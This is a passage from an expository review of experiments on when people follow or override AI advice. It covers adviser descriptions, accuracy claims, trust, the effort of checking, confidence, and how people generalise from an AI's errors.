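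Participants estimated quantities such as the length of a red line or how many people in 100 would find one painting more creative than another. After each estimate, they saw an adviser's suggestion and gave a final answer. In one experiment, the human adviser was another Mechanical Turk worker who had scored higher than most people in an earlier study. The AI adviser had the same record and an impressive name, such as "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System". Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45.

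In the next experiment, the human adviser became a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity, and the machine became an algorithm that combined several workers' answers. Everything else, including the advice, stayed the same. People now gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45, so the result changed from algorithm appreciation to aversion.

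Hou and Jung then tested six descriptions together, showing each participant one human and one machine.

| Description | Weight of advice | Rated expertise (sum of three ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| AI that scored higher than most participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
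| Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Worker who scored higher than most participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

The descriptions made more difference for humans than for machines. The weight people gave to advice ranged from 0.41 to 0.69 across the human advisers, but only from 0.51 to 0.61 across the machines. Once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, the only clear differences were between the experts and the other two humans. The average weight was similar for humans (0.52) and machines (0.56). Researchers who compared only one of the human descriptions with one of the machine descriptions could have found aversion, appreciation or neither, depending on the pair they chose.

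Hou and Jung generated the advice by taking each participant's own first answer and adding or subtracting a random number between 6 and 9. The advice therefore contained no information about the right answer, and anyone who knew this should have ignored it. Participants moved most of the way towards it when they thought it came from experts. This is direct evidence that a description alone can make people defer, even when deferring cannot improve accuracy on average. It is not evidence about how well people choose which advice to override, because none of the advice was better than any other.

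Hou and Jung attribute the effect to perceived competence, since participants' ratings of the adviser's expertise statistically accounted for the differences in how much weight they gave its advice in the two experiments that reversed the preference. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that descriptions matter. Participants rated the adviser after deciding how much to use its advice, so some may have called it an expert because they had just followed it. The samples were also small, because the researchers kept only 47 of 120 people in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. Their preregistered rules for removing careless participants excluded anyone who moved far away from the advice or far beyond it. Many of these people were probably dragging the slider at random, but some may have been rejecting the advice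 deliberately.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

If people check an AI less when they think it is good, a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument with a mathematical model of a recruiter deciding whether to accept a candidate. She can follow the AI without effort, or study the application herself, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Studying it is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than the effort required, measured as a share of what a right decision is worth to her.

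For example, suppose she values the effort of studying an application at 20% of the value of a right decision. If an AI is wrong about 25% of candidates and she can't tell which, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. If a better AI is wrong about 15%, she follows it every time and makes 15 mistakes in 100. In Dell'Acqua's full version, the AI gives a clearer signal about some candidates than others, and she studies only the doubtful ones, which are fewer when the AI is more accurate. Her decisions are perfect with a useless AI, because she checks everything, or a flawless one, because she has nothing to correct, but worse with an AI in between.

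This mechanism depends on what the recruiter believes about the AI. If she underestimates it, she will check more, and Dell'Acqua proves that in his model the extra checking never makes her decisions less accurate. But the proof assumes that checking always works. If she is right only 72% of the time after studying an application, she would do better to follow an AI that is right 85% of the time, unless she can tell which of its recommendations to doubt.

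Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI's help and feedback on each decision. The results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

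| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score from following the AI every time | – | About 75% | About 85% |

Recruiters with the better AI overrode it less often and spent less time on each application than those with the weaker AI, as the model predicts. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent 50% longer. The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, since the difference seems to come more from the weaker AI making people careful than from the better one making them careless. Recruiters in every group opened about the same number of sections of each application, so the extra time did not go into uncovering more information.

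The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The finding is based on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The group with the weaker AI averaged about 7.4 and the group with the better AI about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters would have done much better by following the 85% accurate AI every time. Their overrides lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

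The published averages also make it possible to estimate which recommendations the recruiters overrode. On a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Let F be the share of recommendations that recruiters followed, A the share of decisions they got right and E the AI's error rate. Then

share of all decisions in which they followed a wrong recommendation = (F − A + E) ÷ 2

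With the better AI, recruiters overrode a wrong recommendation in (0.739 − 0.744 + 0.15) ÷ 2, or about 7%, of all decisions. Since 15% of its recommendations were wrong, they overrode about half of the wrong ones. They also overrode about 22% of the right ones. By the same calculation, recruiters appear to have overridden about 95% of the weaker AI's wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones.

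The 95% rate is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time and their instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls. A recruiter who ignored the weaker AI completely would also agree with it by coincidence about 61% of the time, if the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and that is more often than the recruiters followed it. Some feature of the data or the statistical adjustments may explain this, and small changes in the averages would change the estimate considerably. If the rates were reliable, they would be strong evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI had become better at recognising errors, and not just more willing to override.

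The experiment also can't separate the effect of the recruiters' beliefs from that of the AI's real quality, because both varied. The groups worked with different algorithms, read different descriptions and learned from eight rounds of feedback. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes in about 15% of cases, while the others read that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes in about 25%. Collins doubts that the percentages mattered. The speed-dating experiment partly supports him, since people did not distinguish clearly between claims of 60% and 70%, or 90% and 95%, but they did distinguish between 70% and 90%.

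Collins suggests describing the better AI to recruiters in the more modest words used for the weaker one. If recruiters then checked its recommendations more, a company could counter complacency without using a worse algorithm. But more checking might not improve their decisions, because recruiters already overrode too many of the better AI's correct recommendations, and a modest description could lead them to override even more.

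A newer experiment suggests that the effort of checking can also make people reject good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues gave people a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group received advice on every decision. The other learned that the AI would advise selectively, and the researchers randomly chose some decisions on which it gave no advice. All the advice was appropriate, and nobody found out whether their answers were right.

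People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while others tended to accept less. The self-described experts' acceptance fell over repeated decisions, but less so with the selective AI. The researchers attribute this to the burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement, not to a change in beliefs about its competence. But such a change is also possible, because an AI that advises only sometimes may seem to know its limits. Since none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the experts would also have accepted errors more readily.

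### Hype and sham AI

Advertisements and news stories can raise people's expectations of AI without giving any accuracy figure. Some experiments have studied such expectations using placebos, as in medicine. Participants believe an AI is helping them when no AI is present, so any difference must come from their expectations.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles. In an experiment with 369 people, some read that an AI would adjust the difficulty by analysing their faces through a webcam, some that it would respond to their errors, and some that they would have no help. All worked under the same conditions. People told they would have an AI's help expected to do better, but their error rates did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and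 without the supposed AI. They rated their performance higher with it, but their error rate again did not change significantly.

In later work, a negative description of an AI had surprisingly little effect. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, asked people to identify letters shown for a twentieth of a second. Participants wore electrodes on their fingers and believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels in one half of the session. Half of the participants read that the system had improved performance and was reliable. The other half read that it had worsened performance and raised stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky".

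Both groups expected to do better with the AI. They also did slightly better when they thought it was on, whichever description they had read. In a statistical model of their response times, they also appeared to gather information faster. The laboratory sample had only 64 people, but an online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Similarly, a claim of 50% accuracy raised trust in a deception detector. Many people may already assume that an AI will help, and a warning may do little to change this.

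Neither experiment shows that hype makes people override AI less often, because neither gave participants an AI's answer to accept or reject. Kosch and colleagues measured expectations, self-ratings and puzzle performance, and Kloft and colleagues measured expectations and performance at identifying letters. Kloft and colleagues also describe an experiment by Villa and colleagues in which high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks, which is a change in behaviour but not an override.

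Few studies of hype measure overrides. A direct test would show people marketing or news coverage, then give them all the same mix of right and wrong advice and record how often they overrode each kind. The closest is Hou and Jung's comparison of an AI that had outscored most people with a computer picked at random. Participants weighted the AI's advice at 0.61 and the computer's at 0.56, a difference that could be due to chance. The result offers little evidence that an impressive description of a machine greatly increases deference, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

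A maker's reputation might matter too. In an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, described by Yin and colleagues, people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes. Their choices depended mainly on who had produced the model, how much data it had learned from and how accurate it was said to be. The experiment didn't test whether people would accept wrong predictions from the model they preferred. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that describing AI in human terms affects how people understand it and what roles they let it take on. The paper reviews concepts and risks, and doesn't test whether such language affects whether people override AI.

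Hype could also make people override an AI more if it leads to disappointment. Kosch and colleagues describe a study by Michalco and colleagues in which people read favourable ratings before playing a game. Those who then found the game unenjoyable rated it more harshly than they otherwise would have. The speed-dating experiments hint at a similar effect with AI. People generally relied on the model more after learning that it was more accurate than they were, but not when its record fell far short of the accuracy they had read about. An exaggerated claim might therefore lead people to override a model that is still better than they are.

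## Do people who distrust AI override it more?

Accuracy claims can change people's beliefs about an AI, but people also differ in how much they trust AI before they read any such claim. People who distrust the particular AI they are using tend to override it more, but a general preference for human advice over AI advice has little effect on whether they override it.

### Trust and wrong answers to puzzles

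Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a strong link between distrusting AI and overriding it in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants were given seven puzzles that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Before typing an answer, participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, always with a short explanation.

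In the first study, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which means people had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and a c of about 1.1, which means they had to be very suspicious of an answer before they overrode it.

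People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Participants followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give one, but their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 points lower than that of people without it. If the chatbot made no difference when they didn't follow its wrong answer, roughly a third of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right answer, and they would have got the others wrong anyway.

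Participants who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, enough to take someone from following half of the wrong answers to following about 78%.

This could mean that trusting people are less willing to override the chatbot in general, or that they are worse at recognising errors. The first explanation fits the results better. In the second study, trust predicted how often people followed the chatbot's answers, counting right and wrong answers together. Across all three studies, trusting people's accuracy also depended more on whether the chatbot was right, as it would if they were less willing to override it.

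By contrast, people with higher intelligence test scores followed fewer wrong answers in the first study, but scores did not predict how often people followed the chatbot overall in the second. Ability may therefore help people choose which answers to override, though comparing two studies provides only suggestive evidence.

Participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, which weakens this evidence. Someone who had just followed the chatbot six times may have reported high trust for that reason. The same problem affected Hou and Jung's ratings of expertise.

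Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But they identify it from the final answer, so a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without thinking.

### Trust that changes from one question to the next

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked about trust before each decision, which avoids the problem of timing. Each participant worked through 30 questions with a simulated AI. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task. Sixty people with university degrees answered school science questions, and 20 doctors chose diagnoses from lists of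 symptoms. The AI was right 71% of the time, except in one version of the science task, where it was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

The researchers took the cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and grouped them by the participant's latest trust rating. At higher levels of trust, people switched to the AI's answer more often, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment. Over-reliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), and under-reliance fell (−0.90 to −0.74). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

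Trust therefore increased one type of error and reduced the other. This again looks like a change in how willing people were to contradict the AI.

The correlations make the link look closer than it is, because they compare the averages of groups of decisions. Suppose people follow 20% of wrong advice when their trust is 2, 30% when it is 5 and 40% when it is 8. These averages correlate perfectly with trust. Yet knowing someone's trust would help little in predicting a single decision, because people at all three levels override wrong advice more often than they follow it.

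Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from their interactions with the AI, but none of their methods could accurately identify when trust was high or low. They also cite earlier studies in which a general tendency to trust did not predict how much people relied on AI. Whatever their general tendency, people may distrust an AI that has just misled them or come to trust one that keeps being right.

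### Preferring human advice but using both

Preferences for human advice have an even weaker connection with behaviour. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people to rate their preference for AI or human advisers from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human). The average was about 57, a slight preference for humans. Participants then played an investment game for money. In each round they chose an amount to invest, received advice from either an AI or a human, and could revise the amount. One study had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the other had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

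People gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advice. Those with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, but Musso and Kappes conclude that preferences "barely matter". People's stated intention to take the advice better predicted how much weight they gave it.

Participants were comparing a human adviser with an AI when they stated a preference, but each had advice from only one when revising an investment. Someone might have preferred a human adviser and still thought the AI's advice was worth using. The average preference was also close to indifference, so these studies show that a mild preference has little effect on behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about people who actively distrust AI.

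Even a good reason for distrust may not make people override an AI more. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers said a bank provided it and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive had significantly less influence. Either the disclosure did not lower people's trust in the chatbot, or they trusted it less and followed it anyway.

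### The effort of checking

People who distrust an AI may still follow it because checking is too much work. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters check only when the likely gain is worth the effort, so trust should matter when it changes whether checking seems worthwhile.

Suppose checking an AI's answer to a puzzle always reveals the right answer, but people only bother if they expect to gain more than 10 cents. One person thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and another thinks it is wrong 40% of the time. If a right answer earns 20 cents, the first expects to gain an average of 2 cents by checking and the second 8 cents, so neither checks. At 50 cents, the expected gains are 5 cents and 20 cents, so only the more distrustful person checks. At $2, both do. If people decide this way, trust affects behaviour mainly when the stakes are moderate, which may be one reason studies disagree about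 how much it matters.

Two of Shaw and Nave's experiments varied people's time or incentive to check the chatbot's answers. In the second study, 485 people had either unlimited time or 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 450 people either received no payment for accuracy or earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. The group paid for accuracy also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how often people overrode the chatbot after consulting it, along with d′ and c calculated from these rates.

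| | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 19.7% | 25.4% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 27.7% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| No payment or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Payment and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate of corrective overrides and reduced harmful ones. Most of the change was in d′, which means people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, trust and claims about the AI's accuracy mainly affect how willing people are to override.

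Lower trust in the chatbot doesn't seem enough to explain the effect of the feedback. People could have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable, since it was wrong about half the time, but that alone should have led them to override more of its right answers too, and they overrode fewer. They also did better on the one puzzle that everyone solved without the chatbot. In their group, 64.2% got it right, compared with 42.4% of the other group. The most likely explanation is that they worked harder on the puzzles and so had more answers of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

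Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers they received. When the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, they solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% without it.

The study can't separate the effects of payment and feedback because the same group received both. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with film questions varied only the payments, which helps a little. When the model's answer appeared automatically, paying people for accuracy raised the share of questions they got right from 7% to 14%. Almost all of the advice was wrong, so nearly every right answer was a corrective override. Money alone can therefore increase these overrides, but the experiment can't show whether people also became more selective, because there was almost no right advice to reject. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel in a 2000 paper by Skitka and colleagues, in which holding people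 accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

The results for time pressure fit the effort account less well. If people follow an AI to save effort, those in a hurry should follow it more. But in the table, people with 30 seconds overrode wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time, and they overrode right answers more often. The difference between the time limit's effects on wrong and right answers could be due to chance. In another analysis in the same paper, the time limit raised the share of wrong answers that people followed by about four points, to 80%. The two analyses may treat people who ran out of time differently.

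The second analysis shows the effect of time pressure more clearly. When the chatbot was wrong, people under time pressure who consulted it rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, compared with 37% for people who received payment and feedback. Some of those in a hurry evidently suspected the answer was wrong but had no time to work out a better one.

### The attraction of having an answer

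Effort can't fully explain why people with access to an AI stop saying "I don't know", because saying it is easier than consulting the AI. In another experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants had to ask for the model's answer. "I don't know" responses still fell from 44% without access to 3% with it, so most participants took an extra step to answer a question they could have left blank.

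Without payments, people with access to the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without access. Many participants must have given up right answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the average from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Payments only partly corrected this. When a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing, people without the AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time, and those with access said it 8% of the time. Combined with their accuracy, these figures imply that people without the AI lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, while those with access lost about 36 cents.

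Marcoccia and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may trust the AI, they may feel that it's easier to commit themselves when an answer is available, or a fluent answer may remove the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make them stop. The experiments can't distinguish between these. Only the first is about perceived competence. If either of the others is right, someone could follow an AI without thinking highly of it.

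Because the advice was wrong by design, these results don't show how much harm AI advice does in general. With a reliable AI, people who replaced "I don't know" with its answer would usually be better off, though nobody has tested whether they would do so as often. The newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest of the six questions right. Participants never saw the model's name, so they had to rely on their expectations of AI in general.

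### Confidence in one's own answer

Whether people follow an AI also depends on how much they trust themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as the result of weighing confidence in a system against confidence in one's own ability, and cites recent work suggesting that self-confidence may matter more. People who distrust an AI may therefore still follow it if they have even less confidence in their own ability.

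Disagreeing with an AI may also make people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much the other player had given them. They rated their confidence in this prediction, saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below the first prediction.

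Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. An override can therefore leave a person less certain, even when she keeps her original answer. People who expect this may accept an estimate to avoid the doubt, although the experiment doesn't test that.

The drop also has simpler possible explanations. Confidence might have fallen somewhat even without advice, and the experiment had no group without advice to test this. Those who rejected the estimate may also have started out more confident, which would have left more room for their confidence to fall.

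Self-confidence is a useful guide to when to take advice only if it reflects accuracy. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Relying more on a competent adviser when unsure is sensible, but the estimate here was scripted, so the results don't show that doing so improved anyone's predictions.

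Other experiments found that AI made people more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people with the chatbot reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* found that AI advice could make people overconfident, in an experiment where 458 people classified images. The effect was smaller when people could see how certain the AI was.

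The timing and content of the advice may explain the difference. Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the chatbot before committing to an answer, and many adopted its answer. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already made a prediction, and the supposed AI always contradicted it. Both effects could encourage people to defer to AI, since following it can make them surer than they should be, and rejecting it can make them doubt a judgement that may be right.

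### Answering first and slowing down

If people defer to an AI because they see its answer before thinking about the question, making them answer first should reduce deference. Buçinca and colleagues studied this in 2021 as one form of "cognitive forcing", adding a step that makes people stop and think. Srinivasan and Thomason cite the study as evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance.

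But answering first is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments answered first, and they still accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high. People who answer first can see when the AI disagrees with them, but if they trust it, they may take the disagreement as a sign that they were wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested extra steps that appeared only when a participant's trust was very high or low. In one version of the science task, people whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision. The pause reduced over-reliance. It also reduced the total of over-reliance and under-reliance and raised accuracy, so people were not simply rejecting more correct and incorrect advice alike. For people with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown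 before its answer, had little effect.

Matching explanations to people's level of trust also helped. When trust was high, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance at these moments fell by 10 to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8 to 20%. When trust was low, the AI gave an explanation supporting its answer, which reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31%. Showing either kind of explanation on every question was less effective and sometimes made decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that showing supporting explanations every time exposed people to many misleading ones, and that people looked less closely at counterarguments when they saw them on every question.

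Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the benefit attributed to the explanations may have come from slowing down. Each version of the experiment also had only 20 or 30 people per group. The method would be awkward to use outside the laboratory because it depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI at each moment. The researchers could not infer this reliably from people's behaviour, so they had to ask participants after every question.

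## How do people judge what an AI is good at?

People's trust in an AI changes as they use it because each answer is evidence of its competence. But an answer to one question is only indirect evidence about the next, so users have to guess where else the AI is likely to be right. They rely on that guess when deciding which outputs to override, so a bad guess can lead them to reject reliable answers and accept unreliable ones.

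### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people judge what a language model can do. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles.

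For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a program to predict when they would, and the predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

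People can reasonably learn more from an AI's errors than from its successes. Someone who expects a model to be right 90% of the time learns little when it is right and more when it is wrong. But she may generalize from the error to questions where it isn't relevant.

Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can be less useful if people overestimate what else it can do. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while a second can also answer questions about multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic will use it for nothing else and get no wrong answers. If she decides that the second can do all mathematics and asks it ten questions of each of the three kinds, it will get the ten single-variable calculus questions wrong.

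The researchers also compared eight models' real answers with the program's predictions of what people would expect. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched these predictions best when the researchers assumed that people use a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. It matched them worst when the researchers assumed that people need to be 99% sure, which makes sense if a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. But at that threshold, all the models scored between 0.38 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users more, especially since the researchers predicted people's beliefs about these models instead of asking them.

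### Assuming that AI finds the same things hard

People seem to assume that questions hard for humans are also hard for AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether this is true using 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. It measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about one in five problems, whether they were easy or hard for people.

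Another 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. But they misjudged which problems it got wrong, putting its chances at around 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Someone with these beliefs will tend to follow the AI too readily on easy problems, where she could catch its mistakes, and override it too readily on hard ones, where she is most likely to be wrong herself.

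Participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, and revised their estimate for a hard one. Their estimates rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. A success on a problem that 80% of people fail raised estimates by about 11 percentage points more than a success on one that 10% fail. The difference in difficulty had about half as much effect after failures.

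This is a good way to judge a student, because a student who fails easy problems will probably fail hard ones too. Applied to an AI, it can go wrong after a single answer. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects the following accuracy:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| If the AI is strong | 99% | 90% |
| If the AI is weak | 80% | 50% |
| Average expectation | 89.5% | 70% |
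| Real accuracy | 70% | 70% |

She then sees the AI get an easy question wrong. A weak AI would do this 20% of the time and a strong one 1% of the time, so she now thinks the odds are 20 to 1 that it is weak. Her estimate of its accuracy on hard questions falls from the correct 70% to 52%. If she can answer 60% of the hard questions herself, she will now prefer her own answers and do worse.

If she instead sees it get a hard question right, the odds become 9 to 5 that it is strong, and her estimate for easy questions rises from 89.5% to 92%. If she gets 91% of easy questions right herself, she now follows the AI on them, and her accuracy drops to 70%. In both cases she reasons correctly from the evidence, but she wrongly assumes that an AI that does badly on easy questions must do even worse on hard ones.

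Experience doesn't always correct this assumption. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people each played 60 rounds in which they assigned a problem to a human or an AI and saw whether their choice solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems, which were labelled blue, and 23% of the hard ones, which were labelled green. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who would attempt ten more problems of each colour. They could expect 14.4 right answers by using humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, compared with 13.2 by using the AI for everything.

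The researchers gave the AI a name and human-like language for half of the participants, and described it to the others as a "black box". In the black box group, 15% of participants used the AI for everything, compared with 34% in the human-like group, and 73% made the best choice, compared with 55%. The extra people who chose humans for the easy problems still chose the AI for the hard ones, so the black box description did not simply make people less willing to use AI. This is good evidence that changing people's beliefs can help them decide where to rely on an AI, although the sample was small and the coloured labels made the two kinds of problem unusually easy to tell apart.

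*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI as "jagged" because it can answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A model can therefore be very accurate on average and still be hard to use well.

### Learning from errors

Automation researchers, including Mary Dzindolet and Poornima Madhavan, have suggested that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and therefore react strongly when one makes a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux's results partly support the first half of this idea. Participants gave a 100% chance of success in 43% of their predictions about ChatGPT, compared with 14% of predictions about a human. But only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT 100% on every problem. Most participants expected it to be perfect on some problems and fallible on others.

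High expectations can't fully explain why people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. In the 2015 admissions experiment by Dietvorst and his colleagues, people who had not seen the model's forecasts already expected most of them to be wrong, but seeing its errors still made other participants less willing to use it.

Errors that a person would never make may be especially damaging. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Half saw misunderstandings that a person might also make, and half saw stranger ones. In the researchers' example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

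Participants could then choose a link to Dewey, the chatbot, or to articles on parenting. After the more understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after the strange ones. Few people in either group went on to use the chatbot (3.3% and 1.3%). Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so its strange errors were poor evidence that it was incompetent.

A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a much weaker effect. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 23 cents after failures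 on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be did fall more after failures on simple diagrams, so their opinions may have changed without much effect on their choices.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's judgments depend on how clearly they can see where a tool fails. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made either pattern easy to notice. Users may judge an AI by what humans find difficult mainly when they can't see a pattern in the AI's own record.

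The bids also suggest people reacted too little to the number of errors. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration and didn't mind risk, they should have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. They actually bid 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted they could do this well. That could explain why the bids were low, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell by only 22% when the tool's success rate fell by 44%.

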